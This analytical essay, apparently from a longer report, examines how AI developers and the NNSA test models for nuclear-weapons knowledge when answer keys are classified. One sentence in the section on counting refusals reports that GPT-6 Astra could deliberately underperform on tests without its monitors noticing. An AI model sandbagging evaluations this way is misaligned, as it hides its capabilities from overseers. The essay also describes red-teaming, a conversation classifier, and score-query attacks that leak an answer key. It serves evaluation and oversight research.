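AI developers already test their models for dangerous knowledge, including in biology, where experts are free to talk. Such a test needs questions, an answer key, graders and, ideally, a comparison group of people who answer the same questions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a typical case in its *o1 System Card* (2024), the report it published on the model's tests. OpenAI and the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote long questions about biological threats, with a detailed marking scheme. A second model graded the answers, and a trusted biosecurity expert checked its grades. In a related exercise, 46 biology experts compared the model's answers with human experts' answers and judged the model's more accurate 75% of the time.

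Much of this is impossible when the subject is nuclear weapons.

| Part of the test | Biology | Weapon design |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Specialists write them | Uncleared specialists can write them, but cannot tell which details matter most |
| Answer key | Specialists can agree on one and check it by experiment | Outsiders have one only for unclassified facts |
| Graders | Experts, or a model that an expert has checked | Cleared experts may not tell outsiders the grades; others cannot check the answers |
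| Comparison group | Human experts | Uncleared engineers, on unclassified questions only |

The lack of an answer key is the most serious problem, because the grades depend on it. OpenAI wrote that it had used no classified information, which "limits our ability to assess certain steps" in developing a weapon, and that a comprehensive test would require the Department of Energy's collaboration. It repeated both statements in its February 2025 *Deep research System Card*, which covers a tool that searches the web and writes reports.

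### Questions with public answers

Evaluators can build a reliable answer key from textbooks and declassified documents. Anyone can look up how a civilian reactor works or when the United States carried out a particular nuclear test. A model's score on such questions measures how well it reproduces and applies published knowledge.

Questions about declassified facts are a biased sample of nuclear knowledge. Officials declassified those facts because they judged the release safe, so the answers outsiders can check are mostly the ones that would help a weapon-builder least. Two models could both score 95% on these questions even if one got most of the classified details right and the other got nearly all of them wrong.

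Evaluators can also test related skills. OpenAI's larger nuclear test has 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing subjects relevant to preventing the spread of weapons, such as reactor physics, detection and enrichment. The o1 model beat an older model, GPT-4o, by 20%, and deep research beat o1 by 3%. According to OpenAI, all the models except GPT-4o scored about the same, so by early 2025 the test no longer distinguished new models well. The skills are relevant because a good physicist can work out some things that nobody has published, as the designers in the Nth Country Experiment had to. But answering engineering questions correctly does not show that a model can design a weapon.

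A smaller set of 87 questions is more closely related to weapons. It covers expert knowledge that OpenAI calls "unclassified but potentially sensitive", including some that people normally learn through practice. On this set, o1 scored 70% and deep research scored 74%.

Scores of about 70% don't show how much these models knew of what a bomb-builder needs. OpenAI lists ten topics (its text says nine), and most of them concern radioactive sources, sabotage, theft or detection. Only enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices are close to the core of what the Department keeps secret. If OpenAI spread the questions evenly, about 17 covered those two topics. A model that got all 17 wrong could still score 80% by answering the other 70 correctly, so a model that scored 70% could have got all, some or none of the 17 right.

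The set also has only 87 questions, so the margin of error on a score of 70% is about ten percentage points either way. The gap between the two models is three or four questions. Guessing may also have inflated the scores. If each question had four options, a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 70% on average.

Human scores would make these numbers easier to interpret. On a biology test of practical know-how, the median expert scored 57% and a consensus of experts scored 80%, so readers of the o1 card can roughly compare the models with experts. When OpenAI discusses its nuclear results, it compares the models only with each other. The no-comment rule does not explain the lack of a human comparison, since uncleared nuclear engineers could have taken the same test.

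### Private questions and public benchmarks

Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both sets of nuclear questions, and OpenAI kept them off the internet. Otherwise a model might have memorised the answers or, in the case of deep research, looked them up. But other nuclear engineers can't check the answer key, and if one of its answers is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point.

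OpenAI also could not be certain that the questions were legally unclassified. It knew it had not used classified documents, but work based only on public sources can still be Restricted Data.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is one of the best-known public benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. According to OpenAI, it has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Despite its name, it does not cover nuclear weapons. Anyone can inspect the questions, but OpenAI considers the benchmark contaminated because models may have seen the answers. OpenAI's deep research system scored 90% on the biology part.

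A nuclear version of WMDP would be awkward to publish. A cleared person who helped write the answer key would be confirming that every answer was accurate. An uncleared author could publish one legally, or at least without breaking the no-comment rule, but nobody could vouch for the answers about weapons. This may be why WMDP leaves out nuclear questions, although the three subjects it covers may have seemed more urgent.

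### Experts without access to secrets

For o1, OpenAI also recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects. They held 42 conversations with a version of the model that the company had not trained to refuse dangerous requests, and rated each one on a scale from Low to Critical. They first rated four conversations High, but OpenAI reclassified those as Low or Medium after other experts reviewed them. The final count was 32 Low and 10 Medium.

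Conversations can reveal things that multiple-choice questions miss, such as whether a model notices a missing step or corrects itself when someone objects. But to rate the danger of an answer, an expert has to judge both whether it is right and how useful it would be if it were. Specialists without security clearances can judge usefulness, and they can check whether an answer is right on textbook matters. They cannot check secret details, just as the Argonne physicists in 1979 could not tell how accurate Morland's diagrams were.

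OpenAI selected its specialists partly for their experience in industry and government. If any had ever had access to Restricted Data, they would have had good reason to avoid judging whether an answer about weapons was accurate. OpenAI does not explain how it handled this possibility. Such a person's rating might reflect what they felt free to consider as well as the model's answer.

Experts can disagree widely even without secrecy. In Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it zero out of four. Chemists can settle a dispute like this by consulting the literature or running an experiment, but physicists without security clearances who disagreed about a secret detail of a warhead would have no comparable way to find out who was right.

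The same card shows why fluent writing is weak evidence of accuracy. Reviewers found figures that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses that "proved to be guesses". People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. An uncleared reader of a detailed answer about weapons is more likely to be in the second group.

### A model as the judge

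Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use one model to grade another. OpenAI could trust its biology grader to some extent because a biosecurity expert had checked it. A developer without access to secrets has nobody who can check a grader on questions about secret weapon details and tell the developer what they found.

Judges of this kind may also share the mistakes of the models they grade. If an error has spread from book to book, the graded model may repeat it and the judge may pass it because it matches the judge's own training text. Extra judges help only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of five judges passes a certain kind of wrong answer 30% of the time. If they err independently, all five will pass such an answer only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If they all learned from the same mistaken books, all five might pass it nearly 30% of the time, and their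 agreement would look like strong evidence that the answer was right.

### How grading errors change the result

Suppose a judge passes 40 of 100 answers about weapons, and it passes 80% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones. The model's true accuracy is then only 20%, because the judge passes 16 of the 20 correct answers and 24 of the 80 wrong ones.

The general formula is:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

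Here p is the true share of correct answers and q is the share that the judge passes. The judge passes a share s of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. With q at 40% and s at 80%, the result depends heavily on f:

| Wrong answers that the judge passes (f) | Answers that are truly correct (p) | Correct answers among the 40 passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | All 40 |
| 10% | 43% | About 34 |
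| 20% | 33% | About 27 |
| 30% | 20% | 16 |
| 40% | 0% | None |

In every row the public would see the same score of 40 out of 100. In the last row the model is always wrong, so every pass is a mistake by the judge. The range is wider if s is also uncertain. For example, a judge that passes half of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones would also pass 40 out of 100 if 75% of the answers were correct.

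Testing 10,000 answers instead of 100 would greatly reduce the effect of luck on the pass rate, but it would not help the evaluator estimate f. To measure f, someone has to give the judge answers already known to be wrong, which requires an answer key. Evaluators can do this for reactor physics. The error rate is probably higher for weapon details, perhaps much higher, because the judge has fewer reliable sources to draw on. Nobody can say by how much without an answer key for those details.

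Graders make both kinds of mistake in practice. Anthropic warned that the automatic scoring in one of its biology tests might reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work, and it plans to retire the test. Its staff could recognise the problem because biologists know what a working result looks like.

Comparing two models with the same judge avoids some of these difficulties. If the judge's error rates stay constant, and it passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, a higher pass rate means more correct answers. But newer models may also write wrong answers more persuasively. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 20%, but its better prose raises f, the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, from 30% to 37.5%. The judge will now pass 46 of 100 answers instead of 40, which will look like progress in nuclear knowledge even though the model is no more accurate.

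### Counting refusals

Some published safety scores measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, not whether its answers are accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow and the share of hostile prompts that the model refuses. The fixed set of hostile prompts covers biology, violence and cybersecurity.

Users and regulators have good reasons to want such scores, which measure a model's behaviour but reveal little about its knowledge. When OpenAI tested deep research on its long biology questions, a version without the final safety measures scored above 20% in every category. The finished version refused to answer and scored 0% on all the steps needed to produce a biological threat. Someone who saw only the second result might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

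OpenAI's nuclear rating for o1 raises the same problem. The company rated the finished model Low after it refused all the prompts that had led to Medium or High ratings. That rating reasonably described the product, but the experts had given a Medium rating to ten conversations with the unrestricted version. If a user found a way around the refusals, the Low rating would provide little reassurance.

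The opposite mistake is to treat every answer as dangerous. In its longer adversarial tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI scored responses by whether they could "meaningfully facilitate" a harmful request. For a question about weapons, this depends partly on whether the response is correct. An evaluator without an answer key could sensibly count any detailed and plausible response as a failure, as a precaution, but a model that invented every figure would then score as badly as one that reproduced an accurate secret.

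A model might also do badly on purpose, so a low score does not necessarily mean it lacks the knowledge. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing, though the company saw this mainly when it had instructed the model to evade them. The finding is not evidence that the model hid any nuclear knowledge.

### Nuclear tests in later system cards

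The public scores of 70% and 74% are for models that OpenAI has since replaced several times. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places nuclear and radiological risks among its "Research Categories", which could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws, still covers nuclear risk as part of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risk.

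The weapons threat models in Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card are chemical and biological. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's section-by-section review of their system card, has headings for biology and cybersecurity but none for nuclear weapons. This suggests that nuclear tests were not prominent in the card, though the review may have left things out. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the company has worked on nuclear risk with the NNSA, which had to keep some of the information classified.

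Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes nuclear information in its CBRN category, which also appears in the April 2026 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers, describes one company, apparently Google DeepMind, that combined multiple-choice benchmarks with open-ended assessments by experts in biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The three public benchmarks the company reported were WMDP and two biology tests, so none provides a nuclear score.

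Developers have reasons unrelated to the no-comment rule to concentrate on biology, which may help explain the shortage of published nuclear results. OpenAI said in 2025 that it focused on chemical and biological threats because they had the lowest barriers to entry. Nuclear material and the facilities to produce it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to conceal. A company with limited time might reasonably test nuclear answers less, even if weapons designers were free to grade them.

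### Whether nobody can know

Some weapons designers know whether a chatbot's nuclear answers are correct, and a government with good laboratories could find out. Outsiders can also establish more than the claim that "nobody can know" suggests.

Open tests can find errors in basic physics. If an answer mixes up its units, contradicts the measured properties of an ordinary material or gets more energy out of a fuel than the fuel contains, it is wrong regardless of what is in the classified files. A professor who has never had access to secrets can point this out in public.

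Checks like these can make the remaining answers considerably more likely to be right. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers about weapons are correct, and open checks expose 60% of the wrong ones without rejecting any correct ones. The checks eliminate 42 of the 70 wrong answers. Of the 58 answers that remain, 30 are correct, so each is about 52% likely to be right, up from 30%. The other 28 are wrong but consistent with everything the outsiders know. The outsiders would need classified data or their own experiments to eliminate them.

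Publishing all 42 rejections would also have a drawback, because it would leave a shorter list that a would-be weapon-builder could use. Uncleared researchers can publish the rejections without breaking the no-comment rule, but they might prefer to report only how many errors they found.

Open tests can also show that a model's general skill is growing. A model that gets much better at nuclear engineering, calculation and searching the literature will probably get at least somewhat better at questions about weapons. This gives good reason to expect more correct answers from newer models, but the tests do not show which of those answers are correct. Poor general skill would be only partly reassuring, because a model that is bad at physics could still reproduce an accurate secret from its training text.

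How harmful an answer is depends on the reader's resources as well as the answer's accuracy. OpenAI concluded that deep research "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing nuclear weapons, and separately noted how hard it is to obtain the necessary material. The argument about material holds even if every answer is correct, so anyone can make it without knowing the correct answers, but it is much weaker for a government that already has the material.

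OpenAI added that its conclusion was "limited by what we can test". The same qualification applies to any claim that the 74% score proves deep research could guide someone to a bomb, because the score does not show how many of the weapon-design questions the model got right.

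## What classified government tests let the public know

A developer needs people with security clearances to check its model's nuclear answers against classified information. In the United States, many of these people work for the NNSA or the national laboratories that design US warheads. They can question a model about weapons and compare its answers with what they know, but the no-comment policy stops them from telling most of the developer's staff what they found.

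### Taking the model to the testers

President Biden set out the fullest official plan for such tests in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024). He told the Department of Energy to build, mainly through the NNSA, facilities where testers could use Restricted Data and classified intelligence about threats. Some tests would run automatically, and in others people would try to get dangerous answers out of the model (red-teaming). Testers would use the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might improve its performance. A model that refuses every question can look ignorant when it isn't, as OpenAI's tests of o1 and deep research showed.

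The plan also called for legal and technical ways to move a company's model into these facilities. This matters because a weapons designer who typed questions into the public chatbot would send them to the developer's computers, where uncleared staff might read them. The questions alone could reveal what a designer thinks is worth asking. On a classified network, the questions, answers and grades stay inside until officials decide what they can release.

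The developer might then get general advice or a list of warning signs, but not a graded set of its model's answers. It could obtain clearances for a few of its own employees, but this would be of limited help because they could not tell their uncleared engineers which answers were right.

### The tests of Claude

The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, in April 2024, before Biden's memorandum. The public first learned of the tests in November, from Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment. The pilot programme also covered a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to run until February 2025.

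Anthropic did not disclose what the testers had found because the work was sensitive. It told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, described a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks, which explains the agency's interest without revealing the results. The NNSA had reason to test a capable model whether or not it expected to find a problem, so the existence of the tests is hardly evidence that Claude knew anything dangerous.

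After a year of red-teaming, the two organisations began to work on safeguards. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program it had developed with the NNSA and the national laboratories to sort conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign ones.

The NNSA used what its testers had learned to compile a list of "nuclear risk indicators", which are signs that distinguish possible weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it be shared with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build the classifier.

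Checking the classifier was harder because the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of invented ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two organizations repeated the process.

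| Information | NNSA | Anthropic | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the first two models tested | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grades for Claude's nuclear answers | Yes, if the testers kept any | Only what the NNSA could release | None disclosed |
| Risk indicators | Yes | Yes | A general description |
| Classifier's results on invented prompts | Yes | Yes | Summary figures |
| Users' real conversations | Withheld to protect users | Yes | No |

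### The classifier's score

The test used more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

These figures are enough to work out the mix of prompts. The classifier got 3.8% of all labels wrong, and every mistake was a concerning prompt that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts. If c is the share of prompts that were concerning, then:

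0.052 × c = 0.038, so c ≈ 0.73

Roughly 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning. In a set of 300, that would be about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and about 80 benign ones. A program that called everything concerning would have scored 73% on the same test, so 96.2% is an achievement, but the overall figure depends on the mix of concerning and benign prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction because it first described the 5.2% as benign conversations that the tool mislabelled as harmful, rather than concerning ones that it missed.

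These percentages measure how often the classifier agreed with labels that people had given to conversations, not how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. If a user asks for the dimensions of a warhead part and the model provides them, the classifier should flag the exchange whether the dimensions are correct or invented. The model could therefore get every weapons question wrong without changing the 94.8% figure.

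The perfect record on benign prompts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were so few of them. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about 45% of the time (0.99⁸⁰), and one that wrongly flags 3% would do so about 9% of the time. Anthropic also refined the classifier over several rounds of feedback, and does not specify in its account whether the final figures came from prompts kept out of that process. If the same prompts were used for both, the classifier would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

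Small error rates matter much more in real traffic, where nearly all nuclear conversations are harmless. The table uses invented counts of 100,000 nuclear conversations and 100 concerning ones among them, and assumes a classifier that catches 94.8% of the concerning ones.

| Benign conversations wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 0 | 100% |
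| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 3% | 95 | 2,997 | 3% |

### False alarms in real conversations

The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, used the added context to correctly label them harmless.

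A second stage like this can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. In the row with 999 false alarms, if the second tool dismissed 95% of them and kept 95% of the correct flags, about 50 false alarms and 90 correct flags would remain. Nearly two flags in three would then be correct, up from one in eleven. However, the two stages together would miss 10 of the 100 concerning conversations, while the first alone missed 5.

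Anthropic's example of a success in real use came from some of its own red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately alarming prompts and did not know about the classifier, which flagged their prompts. This is better evidence than the invented prompts, since the red-teamers were not writing prompts to test the classifier. But they were trying to be alarming, and a person with a real weapons project might write differently. The announcement included neither a false-alarm rate for real traffic nor a count of genuine attempts to misuse Claude.

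### Sorting by subject instead of truth

A filter that flagged only true statements about warheads would reveal which statements were true, though it would seem more precise because it would ignore fantasies and errors. If someone gave it the sixteen conflicting accounts of a component from the earlier example, it would flag only the correct one, revealing all 4 bits without anyone saying anything. Under the Department's definition, a cleared person who supplied the answers for such a filter would have commented on all of them.

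Hiding the filter's reactions from users would not solve the problem, because the developer's engineers need to see those reactions to maintain it. The filter would also contain classified facts, so the developer could hardly run it on ordinary computers or give a copy to a competitor.

A filter that sorts by subject flags all sixteen accounts, and would also flag a seventeenth that someone had made up. An observer learns only that the subject is sensitive, which is already public knowledge for a subject as broad as weapon design. The Department advises officials to say "We do not comment on this type of information", which works for the same reason.

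This protection depends on keeping the subjects broad. If an indicator named a particular material in a particular part, anyone who read the list would learn that the NNSA took that combination seriously. The NNSA's checks on the labels carried a similar risk. An official reveals very little by confirming that a question about building a warhead is concerning. But if the official had changed a label because a figure in the conversation was right, Anthropic's staff would have learned that the figure was right. The NNSA prepared the indicators for sharing, which suggests that it considered this risk, though outsiders cannot check how it handled individual prompts.

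The classifier does not distinguish accurate secrets from worthless fiction, so even a complete count of flagged conversations would measure how often people raise the subject rather than how often Claude gives them something useful.

### Whether there was anything to guard against

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticised the project in WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon. Will It Work?* (2025). She said it assumed capabilities nobody had shown. Anthropic replied that it was preparing for the risks of future models.

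On the public evidence, Khlaaf's description is fair. Anthropic and the NNSA have not published an answer from Claude that would have helped a weapon-builder, or even a statement that the testers saw one. In September 2026, she argued about AI risks in general that "scientific claims require falsifiability", a remark the AI Now Institute reproduces on its website. Outsiders cannot falsify the claim that a model contains nuclear secrets while the people who could settle it must keep quiet.

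The criticism also affects what the tests could establish. If the NNSA found nothing alarming, Claude's training text may have lacked the relevant material. That would be reassuring about Claude, but it would not show that the testers' questions could catch a better-informed model. A list of warning signs based on those questions might then omit whatever the testers never saw. If the NNSA did find something alarming, it could not prove this to Khlaaf without disclosing the answers.

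But the same secrecy weakens her objection as a reason to wait. Testers cannot publish an accurate warhead design to prove that a chatbot produced it. A developer that waited for public proof of danger might wait forever, and this classifier took more than a year to develop and test. Anthropic also wrote only of the need to watch "whether" models could provide dangerous knowledge as they improved. It did not claim that Claude already could, though the criticism might suggest it did.

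Anthropic's reply has its own weakness, since almost any precaution prepares for some future risk. That is a reason to build a filter, but it doesn't show that this one would work against a determined user of a more capable model, or that its benefit outweighs the false alarms. The published evidence on those points is the test with invented prompts and a few anecdotes from early use.

The classifier's existence is weak evidence that the NNSA found something, because a prudent agency might build a filter either way. Some readers may draw that inference anyway, since official action did confirm a secret in the *Progressive* case. The inference would be stronger if the NNSA offered the filter only to companies whose models had alarmed it. But Anthropic intended the approach for any developer that wanted it, so a company that adopts it reveals nothing about its own model.

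### What US policy requires

In October 2024, President Biden put the Department of Energy in charge of testing AI models for nuclear risk. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, was to lead the government's unclassified tests of new models for other dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The White House explicitly excluded nuclear risk from the institute's role.

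The Department of Energy had to try to have its testing capability ready within 120 days, by late February 2025. It had to complete its first evaluation by late April, and no more than 30 days after the NNSA received the model. It had to send the president an assessment by late July and at least once a year after that. Each assessment had to summarise the findings for every model tested, recommend any corrective action and judge whether the test methods were adequate. The recommendations could include steps to stop the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data, so officials had at least considered that a model might reveal some.

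Developers could choose whether to take part, and the Department had no duty to publish any of this. The public could therefore know that a yearly report was due but not whether the president had received it.

President Trump's administration rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, about a month before a second yearly assessment was due. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced it and its accompanying guidance. The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly, and its published text does not require anyone to test models for nuclear knowledge.

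It does require the Secretary of Energy, together with the heads of other agencies, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI technology. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises. It assigns the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard test methods for AI in national security. The president also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, due in early September. The annex could include a nuclear testing duty, but people without access cannot know.

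The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, had already required agencies to develop a different kind of testing, a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Developers may give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence. It does not mention nuclear risk or the Department of Energy, although other agencies may take part "as appropriate".

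The National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic spy agency separate from the NNSA, decides which models count as advanced enough. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that in August the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's key role in the voluntary testing programme but did not name the companies taking part.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two directives as a turn towards caution. For testing AI models for nuclear risk, the published record suggests the opposite, because a specific duty with deadlines has disappeared and nothing public has replaced it. The practical effect may be small, since the NNSA was testing Claude six months before Biden directed it to test models, and the new memorandum does not stop it from continuing with companies that agree. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a web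 page on its national security work, says the Department leads the government's tests of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, but the page has no clear date and may predate the change.

### Other developers

The AI Safety Institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with major developers. The agreements focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A company can therefore truthfully announce that the government has tested its model for national security risks even if nobody with access to weapons secrets has seen it.

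OpenAI has close ties to the weapons laboratories, but mostly for announced purposes other than testing its models. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses of its models and advise on AI safety. In August 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models began running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). The models are there to speed up national security research. Los Alamos also mentions earlier work with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing o1's reasoning.

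Because a model is already on a classified network, weapons scientists could easily find out how good its answers about their subject are. Some probably have in daily use, but they could not tell the public what they learned.

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it helped found. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the classifier. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) covers a related problem, the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities. It raises the possibility that AI could help people acquire material or sabotage a plant, much of which can be discussed without warhead secrets.

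Anthropic was still recruiting for this work in July 2026, when it advertised for analysts to deal with nuclear, chemical and biological harm (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*). Its arrangement with the NNSA is still the one described publicly in the most detail, but neither the 2024 disclosure nor the 2025 announcement included any grades for Claude's nuclear answers.

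## Ways to report results without confirming any single claim

Withholding Claude's grades was the safe choice under the no-comment policy, but it gave outsiders nothing to judge the model by. Officials have several ways to publish more, and for each they need to check whether an uncleared reader could use the published result to learn that a particular claim is true or that it is secret.

### Subtracting one score from another

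Suppose cleared experts mark a model's answers to 50 weapons questions and announce that 31 are correct. Later they drop one question and announce a revised score of 30 out of 49. Because the number of correct answers fell by one, the answer to the dropped question must have been marked correct. If the revised score had been 31 out of 49, that answer must have been marked wrong. A reader who knows the dropped question and the model's answer now has expert confirmation of that answer, although neither announcement mentioned it.

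Readers can make similar comparisons even when no question has been dropped. If two versions of a model differ on only one answer and the score rises from 31 to 32, readers can tell that the newer answer is correct. A breakdown by topic shows whether the model's answer is correct if a topic has only one question. If readers hear that security reviewers had a question removed, they can guess at its classification status without comparing scores.

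The leak is much larger if anyone can request a score. Bricman (2023) points out in *Hashmarks*, a proposal for testing models on dangerous subjects, that an attacker could change one answer and see whether the total went down. For 50 true-or-false questions, the attacker would need one score for the original answers and 49 more for single changes, and could then work out the last answer from the original total. A government office that scored models on request would in effect give its answer key to anyone who made enough requests.

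Even one score reveals something about each answer if the questions and the model's answers are public. A reader who thought each answer was 30% likely to be right would raise that to 62% after learning that the model scored 31 out of 50.

### Secret questions, coarse ratings and single reports

Evaluators can reduce these leaks by keeping the questions secret, publishing a broad rating instead of a score, and reporting on each model only once. The table shows the most information, in bits, that each kind of result can reveal about 50 right-or-wrong grades.

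| Published result | Information, at most | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Every grade | 50 bits | Nothing is hidden |
| Total score | 5.7 bits | Which answers were right |
| Low, medium or high | 1.6 bits | Changes within a level |

If "medium" covers scores from 17 to 33, the subtraction trick fails, because scores of 31 and 30 get the same rating. It still works at the boundary, where losing one correct answer moves a model from 34 to 33 and from high to medium.

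Even a few bits of information can matter a great deal. The National Security Archive quotes 1945 testimony by General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that the big secret was the fact "that the thing went off", and that the world's physicists had learned more from it than they could have from anything else.

Coarse results are also hard to check. Unless the evaluators defined "medium", the term would be as vague as the comparison with Hiroshima in the Nth Country Experiment, which Wellerstein called a "fairly empty phrase". They could probably define it safely, because a definition such as "would save a trained physicist several months" confirms nothing about how weapons work.

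Publishing results only once prevents the comparisons over time that a regulator would most like to have. It also makes mistakes hard to fix, because an evaluator who finds a marking error must either leave the wrong score in place or correct it and risk revealing an answer.

Keeping the questions secret creates a different problem, because outside experts can't check the answer key for errors or judge whether the test covers the right subjects. Evaluators could publish a test padded with harmless questions, which Bricman considers as a way to distract attackers. But the total score would then reveal little about how a model did on the dangerous questions, as with OpenAI's 87-question test.

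Publishing a score can also leak information, even if the questions stay secret. Suppose the NNSA announced that a public chatbot had correctly answered 95% of a secret set of weapons questions. The announcement would not confirm any single answer, but anyone could ask the chatbot their own weapons questions and have good reason to believe the replies. The problem gets worse as models become more accurate. Officials could avoid it by reporting only on models that the public can no longer use, though by then the results might be mostly of historical interest.

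### A panel to vouch for the graders

Outsiders might instead trust someone who has seen the grades and can vouch for them. The Department of Energy wanted its Openness Advisory Panel to vouch for classification decisions in this way, before the Energy Secretary abolished the panel's parent board in 2006.

The Openness Advisory Panel, which first met in July 1996, was deliberately mixed. The twelve members listed in its 1997 report included a lawyer as chairman, a physics professor, the head of a historians' lobbying group, a Lockheed Martin executive and David Albright, who ran an independent institute on nuclear proliferation. They warned that decades of secrecy had made the public suspicious of the Department, and that it could not do its work without public trust.

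The 2018 revision of the Code of Federal Regulations that removed the panel from the rules also dropped a requirement to justify certain classification decisions in writing, on the ground that the published presumptions already explain them. The Department instead expanded its instructions for challenging classification and proposing declassification. Those procedures let people ask for a different decision, but they don't give the public an independent opinion on the existing one.

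A similar panel for AI tests would need access to the questions, the model's answers and the grades, and at least a few members who could grade weapons answers themselves. Nearly everyone with that skill has worked for the weapons programme, so the panel would also need members with no ties to the Department or the developer. Establishing the panel by law would help, since a Secretary could abolish the previous one without asking Congress.

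The panel could check a random sample of the grades instead of re-marking them all. If 5% of the grades were wrong, a random sample of sixty would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). If the panel found no errors in such a sample, it could announce with reasonable confidence that at least 95% of the grades were right. This would describe the graders' accuracy without confirming any claim about weapons.

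To avoid the problem of the fifth question, the panel would have to report on a fixed schedule and choose from a fixed list of conclusions, including "we cannot vouch for this test". If it reported only when it was satisfied, people could infer from its silence that it was not. The public still couldn't check the panel's work, and a dissenting member could hardly give an example of a wrong grade. The panel would have to rely on its members' reputations, and there may not be a dozen people whom both the weapons laboratories and their critics would now trust.

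### Declassifying answers and results

Declassification differs from the other routes because officials deliberately confirm the facts after deciding that it is safe. Under section 1045.105 of the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone may propose it by describing the information in writing, with or without giving a reason, but the section sets no deadline for a reply. People with access to nuclear secrets can also bring a formal challenge, expect a first response within 60 days, and appeal if they have heard nothing after 180 days.

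If officials refuse a proposal to declassify a specific chatbot answer because it is still secret, they confirm that it is. The regulation doesn't explain how to word such a refusal, but it lets people propose reviews of whole collections or subject areas, which avoids the problem. For example, a researcher could ask the Department to review all its AI test results above a certain age without mentioning any claim about weapons. A credible leak can also prompt the Department to consider declassification, but it would be unwise to rely on one.

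The regulation encourages authors to put classified material in a separate addendum when they want the public to see as much as possible. Officials could write AI test reports this way, with the methods, the number of questions and the graders' qualifications in the open part. The Department would still have to review the open part before release.

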